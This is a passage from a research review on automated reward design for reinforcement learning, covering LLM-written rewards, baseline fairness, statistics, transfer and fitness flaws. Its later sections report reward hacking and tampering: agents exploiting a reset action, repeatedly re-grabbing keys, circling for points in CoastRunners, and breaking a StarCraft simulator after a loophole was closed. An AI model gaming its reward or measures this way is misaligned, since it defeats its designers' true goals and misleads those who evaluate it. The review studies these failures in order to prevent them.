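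A reward with the right terms can fail because of its scale. In one case, the reward for lifting the pot was 80 times the square of its height in metres, so a lift of 5 cm earned only 80 × 0.05² = 0.2. The arms kept the pot level but didn't raise it high enough. The model's revision removed the square and raised the weight to 200, so the same lift earned 10. It also halved the weight for balance, and the next policy lifted the pot to the required height.

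Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on the pot and on two tasks for pairs of four-legged robots. In one, both robots have to pass through a narrow gate. In the other, one robot steadies a seesaw while its partner climbs to a platform. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Training | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward by the environment's developers | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Example reward that CRAFT's language model received | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
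| CRAFT's final reward, without subtasks | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Eureka | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| Full CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

The first four rows differ only in the reward, since all of them train one team directly on the final task. CRAFT's final reward beat the developers' reward in all three tasks, but it was far from enough on its own, and for the pot it did no better than the example reward. Most of CRAFT's success therefore depends on the subtasks and inherited policies. Eureka provides the strongest evidence that a better reward helps, raising the success rate at the gate from 0.6% to 83.3%. However, the arms trained with Eureka often lifted the pot in twisted positions that would be hard to reproduce on real robots, which the success rate doesn't capture.

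These numbers are averages over the best three of five trials, which makes the methods look more reliable than they are. Eureka's five trials with the pot succeeded 8, 12, 24, 48 and 52% of the time, so the best three average 41% but all five average 29%. On the seesaw, two of CRAFT's five trials never succeeded, so its average drops from 59% to about 36% when all five are counted. Choi and colleagues argue that failed trials are acceptable in a simulator, because a designer can repeat the training and use only a policy that works. They ran one successful policy for the gate task on two real robots without further training, and it succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts.

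Although the developers' reward gives separate guidance for intermediate steps, teams trained on it almost never succeeded. An expert who saw those results would have kept working on the reward, so beating it doesn't show that a searched reward matches an expert one.

### Which baselines did an expert tune?

| Study | What differs from the baseline | Hand-designed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Urgun | Reward only | Built-in shaping, held constant |
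| Urgun and Gungor | Reward only | Built-in task reward without shaping |
| Li and colleagues, traffic lights | Reward only | The environment's own reward |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward, and selection among partly trained teams | One of three preset shaping rewards |
| Choi and colleagues | Reward, subtasks, inherited policies and resets | Developers' dense reward |

No expert refined any of these baseline rewards for the particular learner and task until it stopped improving. Wu and colleagues came closest, because they wrote their shaping for the task and chose among three versions, but a designer would normally also adjust the weights. The baseline in the object-transport experiment had the same weakness. None of these team studies tests a search against a reward developed as carefully as GT Sophy's.

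Difference rewards are also missing from the baselines, although they did well in the rover, beach and wildfire experiments. An expert could apply them to the damage a team does in SMAX, using a simulator that can replay steps. They would probably help less in Overcooked until the cooks start making deliveries.

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does describe its baselines as human-engineered. It studies vehicle platoons, groups of vehicles that travel together in a coordinated way. A language model writes a first set of rewards and then improves them over several rounds. The paper reports that agents trained on these rewards consistently did better than agents trained on the human-engineered ones, by 10% on average. This margin is much smaller than most of those above, as one would expect if the human rewards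 were good. But the 10% alone doesn't show how good they were, because that depends on how much work went into tuning them for the same learner.

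## What makes a comparison with a hand-designed reward fair?

A hand-designed reward can be anything from one point for success to the result of years of refinement. A search that matches "the human reward" may therefore have achieved a little or a lot. Four kinds of baseline are common, listed here in rough order of strength:

| Baseline | What it is | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | The task's own success signal | The search added nothing to a plain statement of the goal |
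| Environment default | The reward that comes with a simulator, for anyone to use with any learning algorithm | The search found a usable general-purpose reward, which people already had |
| Published shaped reward | A reward that researchers wrote for this task and reported results with | The search matched someone's finished work, though the author may have used a different learner |
| Tuned expert reward | A reward that an expert refined for this task, with the same learner and as many training runs as the search had | The search could have replaced the expert on this task |

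Matching a tuned expert reward is better evidence that a search can replace an expert than beating a sparse reward by a large margin. Most baselines in the team studies were sparse rewards or environment defaults. An expert could probably have improved some of them, such as the constant shaping in Urgun's kitchens and the object-transport reward.

The order in the table doesn't always hold. In the foraging experiments by Wu and colleagues, a hand-designed shaping reward did worse than the plain task reward with one learning algorithm. A study can show how strong its baseline is by also training agents on the weaker baselines.

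Two rewards that both reach 100% success on an easy task may still differ a lot on a harder one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published reward searches that use language models. For the robot-arm tasks, it uses a modest learner, PPO with its standard settings, because a stronger one solves several of these tasks with almost any reasonable reward.

### Reward and learner settings depend on each other

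The best values for settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, depend on the reward. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its value with a discount factor of 0.95, and about 61% with 0.99. An agent with the lower discount factor may therefore need intermediate rewards that an agent with the higher one can do without.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured how much this matters. They took tasks with hand-designed rewards made of several weighted terms, and searched for better weights, better learner settings, or both at once. Their optimiser, DEHB, tries many combinations in short training runs and gives longer runs only to the promising ones. Each search had a budget equal to 133 full training runs for PPO, or 80 for SAC, another widely used learning algorithm.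 They repeated each search five times and trained ten new agents with each result.

The table gives median scores on the task itself. In LunarLander, a probe has to land quickly, so a lower score is better. Ant and Humanoid are robots that have to walk far. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans a table, and the maximum score is 142.

| Task and learner | Default reward, default learner | Searched reward, default learner | Default reward, tuned learner | Both tuned together |
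|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On Wipe, searching for reward weights with the default learner raised the score by 7 points, while tuning the learner with the human weights raised it by 31. A study that tuned both and compared the result with the untouched default would report a gain of 35 points for its "searched reward", although tuning the learner alone gives most of that gain.

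On LunarLander with PPO, whether the searched weights beat the hand-designed ones depended on how the learner was tuned. The searched weights led to slower landings with the default learner (287 against 273), but to faster landings when each reward had a learner tuned for it (234 against 265).

The fair comparison is between "default reward, tuned learner" and "both tuned together", because they had equal budgets. On Humanoid with SAC, this comparison reduces the searched reward's lead from 2,760 to 1,152, which is still large. On Ant with PPO, the hand-designed weights do slightly better.

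Other people's tuning had already improved the default learner settings, so effects might be larger on a new task without such settings. The results may not apply to searches that write a whole reward function, because this search changed only the weights of terms that people had written.

The Wipe task also shows why neither reward should serve as the fitness measure. When agents from the same experiments are scored by the hand-designed reward, tuning only the learner looks better than tuning both the learner and the reward (134 against 127), even though tuning both led to better cleaning. Dierkes and colleagues found that an agent can collect more of the hand-designed reward by staying in contact with a table it hasn't finished cleaning than by cleaning it quickly.

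*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) extends the point about tuning to algorithms that learn from recorded data. It finds that tuning can substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. It recommends that studies report what they tuned, how they tuned it, their tuning budget, and their rule for picking the winner. A baseline's score should also come from the same version of the environment and the same test procedure as the new method's score. Scores copied from older papers often don't meet this condition.

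### People also fit rewards to one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Each trial uses a particular learner, so the reward they choose may suit only that learner.

To test this, they returned to the hungry-thirsty task, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by fitness, changed one setting of the learner, and ranked them again. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

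When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of the reward functions was 0.07, so a reward function that beat another before the change had only about a 54% chance of beating it afterwards. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 13,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,000 when it was 0.8.

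Some of the disagreement is noise, because each rank is based on only ten training runs. But Booth and colleagues also compared the best reward function for one setting with the top three for another, using 1,000 runs each. In 16 of 18 tests, the function that suited the setting was significantly better.

In one study, 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit their reward, meaning that a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's final reward scored 1,031 with a deep version of Q-learning, while a rejected one scored 138,092.

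This definition of overfitting is broad. The final reward may still have been the best one for the participant's own learner, and testing three algorithms gives three chances to find a failure. But the result shows a risk for later studies, which often use a reward developed with one learner as the baseline for another.

A more basic fault was that, in 53% of cases, the optimal policy under the final reward failed at the task in at least one layout. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each situation was by itself, without considering how rewards add up over time. Beating a reward written in an hour is therefore weak evidence that a search method is good.

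*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) continued this work by asking 11 practitioners to pick the reward function that best matched a domain expert's preferences. They chose from rewards that people had written in the earlier study, and the task was again a version of hungry-thirsty. Because both studies use the same small grid world, it is uncertain how well their percentages apply to robots or teams.

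A reward search can also overfit to the learning algorithm, because it scores every candidate with the same one. It may fit that algorithm more closely than a person would, since it can run more trials. Training agents on both the searched and hand-designed rewards with a second algorithm would show how much of the searched reward's advantage depends on the first.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

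Suppose teams trained on a searched reward win 80% of their battles and teams trained on an expert's reward win 78%. Each average comes from ten training runs and has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54

With ten runs for each reward, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors above and below the estimated difference. The searched reward leads by 2 points, with an interval from about −5.4 to 9.4.

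The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the search matched the expert. The data are compatible with a searched reward that is anywhere from 5 points worse to 9 points better than the hand-designed one. With fewer runs the interval would be wider, so a small experiment could find no significant difference from almost any baseline.

To claim equivalence, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If they choose 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5. Here the interval extends past both limits, so the experiment establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

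The usual equivalence test is slightly less strict and uses the 90% interval, about −4.1 to 8.1, but the result still fails because the upper end is too high. Someone who only wants to know whether the search can replace the expert may only need to show that it is "at most 5 points worse". Only the lower end matters for that claim, so the result passes narrowly with the 90% interval (−4.1) and fails with the 95% interval (−5.4). Researchers should therefore fix the claim, the margin and the confidence level before they see the results.

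More runs would resolve the question. A standard error of 2.5 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 points between single runs. If the difference stayed at 2 points, the 95% interval would fit within the margin after about 55 runs per reward.

Dierkes and colleagues report that joint tuning matches or beats separate tuning. By "matches" they mean that a test found no significant difference. They didn't set an equivalence margin, so this is a weaker claim than saying the two perform equally well.

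### Repeated training and repeated searches

The ten runs in the example above all use the same searched reward, so, like the ten seeds in Urgun's GARDEN study, they don't capture variation between searches. If S searches each produce one reward, and T new training runs test each reward, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_search² / S + σ_train² / (S × T) )

Here σ_search is the standard deviation between the rewards that different searches find, and σ_train is the standard deviation between training runs with the same reward. Suppose they are 6 and 8 points:

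| Searches | Training runs per reward | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.7 |

With one search and ten runs, the spread between runs alone would give a standard error of about 2.5, much less than the true 6.5. Even 1,000 runs from that one search would hardly reduce the true error. Five searches with two runs each, also ten final runs in total, give a much better estimate but need five times as much search computation.

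One search is enough to show that a particular reward function is as good as an expert's, but showing that a method reliably finds such functions takes several. Either way, the final test needs new training runs, because choosing the highest score from a search favors lucky runs. If 80 equally good candidates get one run each and the standard deviation across training runs (σ_train) is 8, the highest score will on average be about 19 points above the candidates' true mean.

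Researchers can also repeat test episodes. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of learning algorithms for teams, trained one team per method and tested each team in 100 new episodes. It limits its conclusions to those trained teams, because another training run might have ranked the methods differently.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six methods, repeating whole searches ten times per task on 15 tasks and five times per task on another six. All methods used the same learner on a given task, and nearly all had the same number of training runs. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the other methods consistently beat another. RF-Agent therefore didn't consistently beat Eureka, although it had clearly outscored Eureka in the study that introduced RF-Agent. That study used different tasks and a different language model, so the two results don't directly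 contradict each other. *A Bird's-Eye View* also tested 30 design choices, many from published methods, and only four clearly helped.

The choice of test matters even more for teams. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers had evaluated cooperative learning and proposed a standard procedure in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a multi-agent method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward shaping, code detail or seed. It also recommends reporting more than the team's return.

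*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends keeping the environments used for development separate from those used for comparison. For a reward search, the final test should therefore use tasks that were not used to score candidate rewards or to tune the hand-designed one.

### Random search as a control

A search may beat a hand-designed reward simply because it tries many candidates. Comparing it with a random search that tries the same number of candidates shows how much of the gain depends on a better search method.

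Dierkes and colleagues included such a control, in which DEHB still tuned the learner but the reward weights were drawn at random. On Humanoid with SAC, tuning only the learner gave 4,881, adding random reward weights gave 5,913, and adding optimised weights gave 6,033. Random weights therefore achieved 90% of the gain from changing the reward with SAC, and 47% with PPO. On LunarLander with SAC, random weights even led to slightly faster landings than optimised ones (171 against 177).

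When a language model writes the rewards, the closest equivalent is to request all candidates at once, without feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks. With 16 candidates, a single round did about as well as several rounds on seven tasks. It did worst on the other three, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. One round of 80 candidates and ten rounds of eight did almost equally well on average.

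The original Eureka study had found feedback more useful than extra first attempts. Newer language models may write better first attempts, or these tasks may be easier. In either case, a search presented as learning from feedback should have to beat a single large round of first attempts.

### The case for replacing reward design with language

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that designing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete for teams of agents. Instead, people would describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would turn the description into a reward function and revise it as the agents learn.

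The argument for describing a team's goal in words starts from the difficulties of team rewards: credit assignment, non-stationarity, and a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. A phrase like "collaborate efficiently" covers sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from mistakes, much of which a weighted sum leaves out. The same description can be used for two agents or twenty, while hand-tuned weights may need retuning. People without programming experience can also read and check the description.

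However, a language model given a description in words still has to choose the weights, which was the harder part in the Gran Turismo study. A different number of agents may also require a new reward function and new training, even if the description stays the same. Su and colleagues acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" can mean many things, and that different models may write very different rewards for it.

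The more serious objection is that the evidence is missing. Their main example of human-level reward design is Eureka, which trained one learner at a time. They acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited, and propose an experiment with four conditions:

- expert-designed rewards from published baselines
- rewards that a language model writes from a description
- rewards that a language model writes and then refines
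- automated alternatives, including evolutionary reward search and rewards inferred from demonstrations

The tasks would include robots that manipulate objects together, traffic junctions, and games where individual and group interests conflict. Su and colleagues expect the language model's rewards to come close to expert performance with about a tenth of the design time, and refinement to close the remaining gap. The article reports no results for these predictions. The team studies in the previous section provide some of the missing evidence, but not a comparison with a tuned expert reward.

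The proposal has several strengths. It counts human hours, uses new task variants that the language model can't have seen, and includes evolutionary search, which would show whether the language model adds anything to automation. It also specifies what would count against the thesis, such as rewards that stay worse than the expert's even after refinement.

But the expert rewards would come from publications, and the plan acknowledges that they may be out of date. Domain experts would check them, which is a weaker test than letting an expert tune a reward with the same learner and budget. Each condition would have ten training runs. If results vary as much as in the example of 80% and 78%, ten runs can't establish a match within 5 points. The plan sets no margin for a match, although it includes equivalence tests for a separate experiment on how well people understand the goals.

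### A short protocol

A fairer comparison would not need new methods, only more training runs and better records:

1. Give the search and the expert the same learning algorithm and the same number of training runs, and tune the learner's settings separately for each reward within that budget.
2. Run a random search with the same budget. If a language model writes the rewards, use a single round of candidates without feedback.
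3. Repeat the whole search at least five times, and train new agents on every result. Ask several experts to work independently too, because one expert's reward is as much a single draw as one search's.
4. Freeze all the rewards and compare them on held-out tasks, with a fitness measure that is independent of them. Choose the equivalence margin beforehand (the next section describes a pre-registered reward search).
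5. Report the human hours on both sides. For the search, these include writing the features, the fitness measure and the prompts, watching the agents, and choosing the final reward.

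## Does a searched reward still work when the task changes or a shortcut appears?

A search scores reward functions only by what agents do in the search environment, so two functions with the same score can still lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid, and every grid in the search contains only dirt and grass. Candidates A and B both give −1 per move and an extra −3 for entering grass. B also gives −20 for entering lava, while A gives nothing for it. Without lava, the two candidates always give the same rewards, so training runs with the same seeds are identical and so are the fitness scores. Now the robot has to learn a new grid, where the direct route takes four moves and crosses one lava square, and a detour over dirt takes six moves:

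| Candidate | Total reward, direct route | Total reward, detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −6 | Through the lava |
| B | −24 | −6 | Around the lava |

More training runs on the old grids would not help to choose between A and B. If the search draws each weight at random between −1 and 1, about half of the candidates will reward the robot for entering lava, and this will not affect their scores.

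### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, but only in the settings the designer had in mind. A designer who was thinking only of dirt and grass could have written A and still want the robot to avoid lava, so the robot should not take A's zero for lava literally.

Their method infers the designer's true objective w\* from the written reward w̃. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment M̃ they are thinking of:

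P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β × expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ )

The number β expresses how good the designer is assumed to be at this. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible objective. Since M̃ contains no lava, the written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about the true weight of lava as it was before.

The robot then plans cautiously by sampling plausible objectives and choosing the route with the best worst-case reward across them. In grid experiments where lava appeared only after the designer had chosen the reward, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in the original environment but conflicting readings for lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors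 classified as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution applies to everything unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The method also did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot had to infer the objective from behaviour planned on these labels instead of on the raw observations.

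An optimiser fits a searched reward to one set of environments, so the reward's weights for situations that never occurred there are no evidence of what the designer wants. But the person who ran the search has an explicit fitness measure and can use it to test the reward in a new setting.

### A search over twelve numbers

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran such a test with a single learning agent. Metoyer pre-registered the study, publishing the search procedure and planned statistical tests before any search results existed. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects.

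The reward functions imitate biological needs. The agent has four needs, each a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Four events relieve them: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and "toggling" (opening or closing a door, or opening a box). Each need has a weight w, an amount of relief per event and a refill rate per step, so a candidate consists of twelve numbers. At every step the agent receives

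V(before) − V(after), where V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

on top of the task's own reward. In the reward function that the CMA-ES search eventually produced, for example, the toggle need has a weight of 0.406, a relief of 0.690 and no refill. The first toggle lowers the need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.406 × 0.5² ≈ 0.10. Every later toggle in the episode earns nothing.

The search used two training tasks. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to fetch an object from behind a locked door. Fitness was the average success rate over all of training, so faster learning also raised it. Each candidate reward got three runs of about two million steps on each task.

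CMA-ES and a random search each tried 120 candidate rewards, which together took 1,440 training runs. The best three from each search then got ten runs per task with fresh seeds, which added 120 runs and brought the total to 1,560. The finalist with the best score in these new runs became that search's winner.

### What happened on fresh seeds

| Search | Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
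|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (winner) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 57 (winner) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random-search finalists. On fresh seeds, every CMA-ES finalist's score fell and every random-search finalist's score rose, completely reversing the order.

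The fall looks like the winner's curse, in which the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck. CMA-ES produces many similar candidates late in a search, so it may suffer more from this than random search. But the random-search finalists were also the highest scorers out of 120, and they rose, which the winner's curse can't explain. Metoyer suggests that the choice of seeds may have mattered, because all candidates in a batch of ten shared them, and that differences between processors added noise. The study tested neither explanation.

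The final evaluation ran each winning reward 20 more times per task. Averaged over the two training tasks, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.593 and the random-search reward 0.581, so the order changed again. The pre-registered tests found no significant difference on either task, but that doesn't show the two rewards are equivalent. The study also ran only one search of each kind, so it can't establish which search method is better.

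Metoyer suggests, without testing it, that random search may have done so well because only four yes-or-no choices matter much: a positive weight for pickups, a positive weight for toggles, and no refill for either need. A random candidate would get all four right with probability 1/16, so about seven or eight of 120 candidates would do so.

The re-evaluation accounted for only 8% of the 1,560 runs. Without it, Metoyer would have reported a score of 0.707 for a reward function that scored 0.587 on new seeds.

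### Transfer to a new task

The held-out task was KeyCorridorS3R2. The agent has to find a key in a side room and use it to open a locked door, with several other closed doors in the way. Metoyer trained new agents on this task with five rewards. The novelty bonus is a standard reward for views the agent has rarely seen in the current episode. A run counts as solved if its success rate averages at least 90% at the end of training.

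| Reward | Held-out task: score | Held-out task: solved | DoorKey-8x8: score | UnlockPickup: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 4 of 20 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0 of 20 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 of 20 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

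On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward significantly beat the random-search reward, the task reward alone and the novelty bonus. Its lead over the random-search reward is the most interesting result because their nearly equal scores on the training tasks did not predict it.

The other two comparators were weak. A fixed rule excluded tasks that were too easy or too hard for agents with only the task reward or the novelty bonus. Only one of four possible held-out tasks, KeyCorridorS3R2, passed, and its best score in the trial runs was 0.053, just above the minimum of 0.05. Agents with only those rewards barely learned the task, so agents with almost any useful extra guidance would have beaten them.

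On KeyCorridorS3R2, the hand-designed reward did far better than the searched one, but it was built with knowledge of the task. Apart from new views, it rewarded only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start, so a person had already identified which pickups and doors matter. The search used only the four general events and had no access to the task. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward also used general events, it scored 0.073, against 0.349 for the CMA-ES reward. The hand-designed reward's lead on KeyCorridorS3R2 may therefore come more from task-specific knowledge than from human skill at setting weights.

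Metoyer suggests a more specific explanation. The searched reward gives credit only for the first door opened, which in KeyCorridorS3R2 may be an ordinary door on the way to the key. Opening the locked door would then earn nothing extra. The hand-designed reward gives credit for opening the locked door, and the need behind it keeps growing until the agent does so. Metoyer could not check this explanation because the saved records don't include which doors the agents opened. The hand-designed reward also differs from the searched one in both its choice of events and its refilling door need. Training agents on a version with only one of these differences would help separate their effects.

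One held-out task can't show how well searched rewards transfer in general. GARDEN's reward programs beat the built-in shaping in all four held-out scenarios, although Urgun notes that the method doesn't guarantee transfer.

### A free reset

Metoyer then added a shortcut by changing MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks. In the modified version, the action set all four needs to zero, so the agent received the whole value of V at once. At the start of an episode, that value is a quarter of the sum of the weights, or 0.64 for the CMA-ES reward. An agent can't get more than that from its needs in one episode.

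New agents learned DoorKey-8x8 with the CMA-ES reward in 20 runs with the reset and 20 without. With the reset, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Metoyer had predicted a collapse before running the test because the reset had a positive payoff.

Even with the reset, an agent earns more by reaching the goal than by failing. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, earns about 0.98 from the task. An agent could press the reset once, collect 0.64, and then solve the task for a total of about 1.6. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.64.

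The reset seems to cause the problem by removing the guidance. In this reward function, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill. Once the agent has reset them, picking up the key or opening the door earns no reward for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to find the goal with little help.

Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from an agent that chooses among its seven actions at random, so they hadn't become fixated on it. Their behaviour stayed close to random. Its entropy, a measure of randomness, was 1.52, compared with 1.95 for purely random choice and 0.39 without the reset.

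With the reset available, the searched reward also scored below the task reward alone (0.136 against 0.286). This result is less certain than the collapse because the two groups used different seeds, Metoyer had not registered a test for it, and agents with only the task reward varied widely between runs.

Hand-designed rewards can fail in the same way. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study with the hand-designed needs, agents solved DoorKey-8x8 in 71 of 80 runs without a reset and in 2 of 80 with one. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that solving the task earned more than any behaviour that didn't in every one, so the learning algorithm had failed to find behaviour that the reward favoured.

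That study also tested penalizing the agent for each reset as a remedy. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents solved 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1, they solved all 20. An expert who knows about a shortcut like this one may therefore need to add only one penalty. Metoyer did not test a reset penalty with the searched reward.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect reward function leads to poor results on the true objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines the narrower term "reward tampering" as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its code, or change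 the information the function takes as input. Metoyer's reset changes the input, because the formula stays the same while the needs fed into it drop to zero.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* also reports reward hacking without tampering. When the needs refilled quickly, some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly because each pickup relieved a need. In DoorKey-8x8, 18 of 20 agents did this when the needs took 30 steps to refill completely.

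Agents gain nothing by dropping and re-grabbing keys under the CMA-ES reward, because its pickup need never refills. They could do this during the search, so a reward function that encouraged it could lose fitness and be eliminated. Across all candidates, those without a pickup refill did score higher on average. But a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains", as Metoyer writes, and the reset didn't exist during the search, so no candidate could lose fitness because of it.

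### Why more optimisation does not repair a flawed fitness measure

So far, the fitness measure has been sound. If it is flawed, the outer loop can exploit it, just as an agent exploits a flawed reward.

A household robot in an example by Skalse and colleagues can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, but the fitness measure counts only the attic. One candidate reward function produces robots that clean the bedroom and the kitchen, and another produces robots that clean only the attic:

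| Rooms the robot cleans | Fitness | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |

The search selects the robot that is worth less to its owner because nothing in the search indicates that the kitchen matters. Using more seeds reduces random error, but this error is the same in every run, so more seeds only make the wrong choice more certain. Testing more candidates helps the search find rewards that get the attic cleaned even more reliably.

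Skalse and colleagues call two measures hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as in the table. If the fitness measure counted the attic and the bedroom, the example would contain no such pair, although the search would still ignore the kitchen. Such safe simplifications are rare. They proved that when policies may choose actions at random in any way, two measures conflict unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The definition is strict because it counts even conflicts involving policies that training would never produce.

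A flawed measure can also look good at first. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which it rose together with the true objective, until the true objective suddenly collapsed while the flawed measure kept rising. In such a case, a small search may give a better result than a large one, but you can't tell this from the fitness scores.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents scored well without pursuing the real goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, that goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored on average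 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A reward search that used either score as its fitness measure would favour reward functions that teach these habits.

Evolutionary searches have long produced solutions that satisfy the stated measure but miss its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) lists misspecified fitness functions, which allow this, as one of its four categories of anecdotes. The correction has to come from outside the search, for example from a person who watches the trained agents and changes the measure.

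### Adding varied tasks and known shortcuts to the search

A defender of reward search can reply that these problems come from narrow searches. If the designer included lava in some grids and a reset in some training runs, bad candidates would lose fitness. Metoyer recommends this, along with using tasks that differ in structure, such as ones with several doors, instead of two tasks that share the same key-and-door sequence.

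This would probably help, but only if the search space contains a better reward function. In Metoyer's space, a reset at the start earns a quarter of the sum of the four weights. To make the reset worthless, penalties for some events would have to offset rewards for others, which could make the reward a worse guide. The designer might do better to add a thirteenth number, a penalty for the reset. The search could choose its size, but a person has to know about the shortcut to add the penalty.

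The fitness measure also has to reflect the harm. Adding lava to the training grids makes no difference if the robot survives the lava and fitness only measures how often it reaches the goal.

Checking for known shortcuts can miss new ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people who used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which language models rewrite programs. Its developers wrote a prompt listing common ways to exploit a flawed measure, and a language model used this list to criticise each experiment before it started. This caught common problems, but new exploits still often emerged during the search. Successful participants watched trial runs, corrected the objective and started again.

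Everitt and colleagues take an approach that doesn't depend on a list of shortcuts. They look for ways to design agents so that tampering no longer gets them more reward, however capable they become. It covers tampering but not other kinds of reward hacking, and it can't correct a fitness measure that leaves out the kitchen.

### Teams of learning agents

No comparable test with several learning agents appears to have been published. GARDEN tested searched team rewards in new scenarios but did not add a shortcut. The closest evidence comes from hand-designed rewards.

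Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents that learned StarCraft battles with a reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that recover over time. The teams let the shields recover and then damaged these units again instead of destroying them. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

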